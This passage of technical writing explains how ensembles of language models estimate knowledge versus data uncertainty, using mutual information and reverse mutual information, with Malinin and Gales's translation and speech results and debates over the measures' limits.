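When all ten models assign 50/50 probabilities, mutual information is zero, which indicates that the uncertainty comes from the task. When they split into two groups that confidently give different answers, mutual information is high, which indicates that the models lack knowledge. Each model's own entropy would not show this, because it is only 0.08 bits. But when all ten give the same confident answer to an unfamiliar input, mutual information is zero, just as it would be if they all knew the answer, so an ensemble can detect a lack of knowledge only if its members are wrong in different ways.

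Ten models with the same architecture and training data may well make the same mistake. For example, the members of the T5 ensemble tested on Wikidata questions agreed more on Russian questions than on English ones. Such agreement is less surprising given Ulmer and Cinà's result that, at least for ReLU classifiers, mutual information also stops changing as the input moves away from the data.

Malinin and Gales also introduce reverse mutual information, which averages the divergence from the pooled prediction to each model's prediction:

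reverse mutual information = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y P̄(y) log ( P̄(y) / P_m(y) )

For the ensemble split into two camps, this measure is 2.33 bits, compared with 0.92 for ordinary mutual information. It grows quickly when one model gives very low probability to a token that is likely under the ensemble as a whole. It is zero when all the models agree, so it can't detect a shared mistake either. It can be estimated from outputs the ensemble has already generated, without sampling from each model separately.

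### Ensembles on foreign text and speech

Malinin and Gales tested these measures on an ensemble of ten English-German translation models and an ensemble of six speech recognisers trained on audiobooks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each kind of unfamiliar input. All three measures are averages over the tokens in the beam-search outputs.

| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
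|---|---|---|---|
| *Speech recognisers* | | | |
| Harder audiobook recordings | 0.769 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| Meetings | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| French speech | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| *English-German translators* | | | |
| Audiobook transcripts | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.726 |
| English with shuffled words | 0.829 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| French sentences | 0.271 | 0.652 | 0.748 |
| German sentences | 0.408 | 0.761 | 0.821 |

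The choice of measure hardly mattered for speech. In translation, total entropy did worse than guessing on French and German sentences because the translation models copied them into the output with high confidence. The models' predictions evidently still differed more for the copies than for ordinary translations, so both kinds of mutual information stayed above 0.5. A version of reverse mutual information computed from whole-sequence probabilities scored higher, at 0.796 for French and 0.892 for German.

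Malinin and Gales attribute the contrast between speech recognition and translation to their inputs. A recording carries information about the language, the speaker and the background noise as well as the words, while a translation model receives only a sequence of tokens. Speech also has one correct transcription, so data uncertainty is low and total entropy mostly reflects how difficult the input is for the model. This fits the results for classifiers, where softmax probability also worked better on tasks with one right answer.

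Knowledge uncertainty was better for detecting unfamiliar text, but total uncertainty was better for finding bad outputs. On English-German news, the prediction rejection ratio was 0.458 for total uncertainty computed from the generated tokens and at most 0.289 for any measure of knowledge uncertainty. Ambiguous sentences can cause mistakes as easily as unfamiliar ones, so a system that withholds bad translations should take data uncertainty into account, even if one that screens for unfamiliar inputs should ignore it.

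The main drawback of ensembles is that M models take M times as much computing to train and run as one, though Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five members. They also recommend comparing methods at equal computing budgets where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with more computing for training. Versions that need less computing share most of their weights across members, but this makes the members more alike. The survey describes the members of one such method, BatchEnsemble, as nearly identical and poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Training even five independent copies is seldom realistic for a language model that costs millions to train.

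### Disputes over the split

The distinction between data and knowledge uncertainty is less firm than the formulas suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the information it receives. For example, a model translating a single English sentence into French often has no way to tell whether "you" should be "tu" or "vous", so the uncertainty belongs to the task. If the whole conversation makes the answer clear, any doubt that remains when the model has that context comes from what it hasn't learned.

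Fakour and colleagues describe the same trade-off in classification. Adding a second feature can separate two classes that overlapped, which lowers data uncertainty. But the same number of training examples is then spread over a larger space, leaving more of it empty, so knowledge uncertainty rises. The same may happen in a language model that accepts longer inputs, since more context resolves more ambiguities but also produces combinations of text absent from its training data.

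A second objection is that mutual information can underestimate disagreement between models that are individually unsure, as Wimmer and colleagues showed in 2023 work that the survey discusses. If half the models assign two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the other half assign 40% and 60%, the two halves favor opposite answers. Total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the models' average uncertainty is 0.97 bits, so mutual information is only 0.03 bits. The same average prediction produced 0.92 bits when each half was 99% sure. The measure therefore depends on how confident the models are as well as on whether they disagree.

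Some researchers compare the models in pairs instead. They can use the expected pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence, which equals mutual information plus reverse mutual information. It is more sensitive to disagreement, but one near-zero probability can dominate the result, and a distribution over 50,000 tokens has many of them. The symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this because it has an upper limit, though it is less sensitive. Gillis and Trappenberg say that only tests on standard datasets can settle which measure detects unfamiliar inputs best.

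These objections weaken the interpretation of the numbers more than their usefulness. Malinin and Gales's measures separated French from English whether or not they isolate a single kind of ignorance. But the formula does not support reading zero mutual information as proof that a model knows enough.

### Does more training data solve the problem?

Larger and more varied training data should help, because if training constrains the gaps between logits only near its examples, more examples constrain them in more places. A model trained on dozens of languages is unlikely to mishandle a French sentence. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 finding by Fort and colleagues that strong pre-trained representations can greatly improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, especially those close to the training data. This supports the argument, but it concerns what a detector can achieve with better internal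 vectors. It doesn't show that a generator's token probabilities become trustworthy.

Recent evidence on model size is mixed. In Ou and colleagues' trivia tests, sequence probability detected errors much better in the larger of two Qwen3 models, but slightly worse in the larger of two Llama 3.2 models. This evidence is only indirect, because all four models were small and the study did not vary the amount of training data separately from model size.

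Using larger models may also weaken ensembles. The survey cites a 2025 finding by Kirsch that the knowledge uncertainty measured by an ensemble collapses as its models get larger, even when they are nominally independent. Some of this agreement is presumably justified, because larger models answer more questions correctly. But if their predictions also agree on inputs they handle badly, they behave like the ten models that all gave 99/1, and adding members would not help. Measuring disagreement separately on correct and incorrect answers to unfamiliar questions would show which effect is larger.

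More training data also changes which unfamiliar inputs remain. Once a model has learned from most public kinds of text, the remaining gaps are likely to include a company's private database, events after the end of training, and rare combinations of familiar facts. Many of these look like ordinary text, which makes them harder to detect as unfamiliar. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's newswire model, for instance, weblogs were far harder to detect than tweets. A larger training set can therefore make confident errors rarer but the remaining ones harder to detect.
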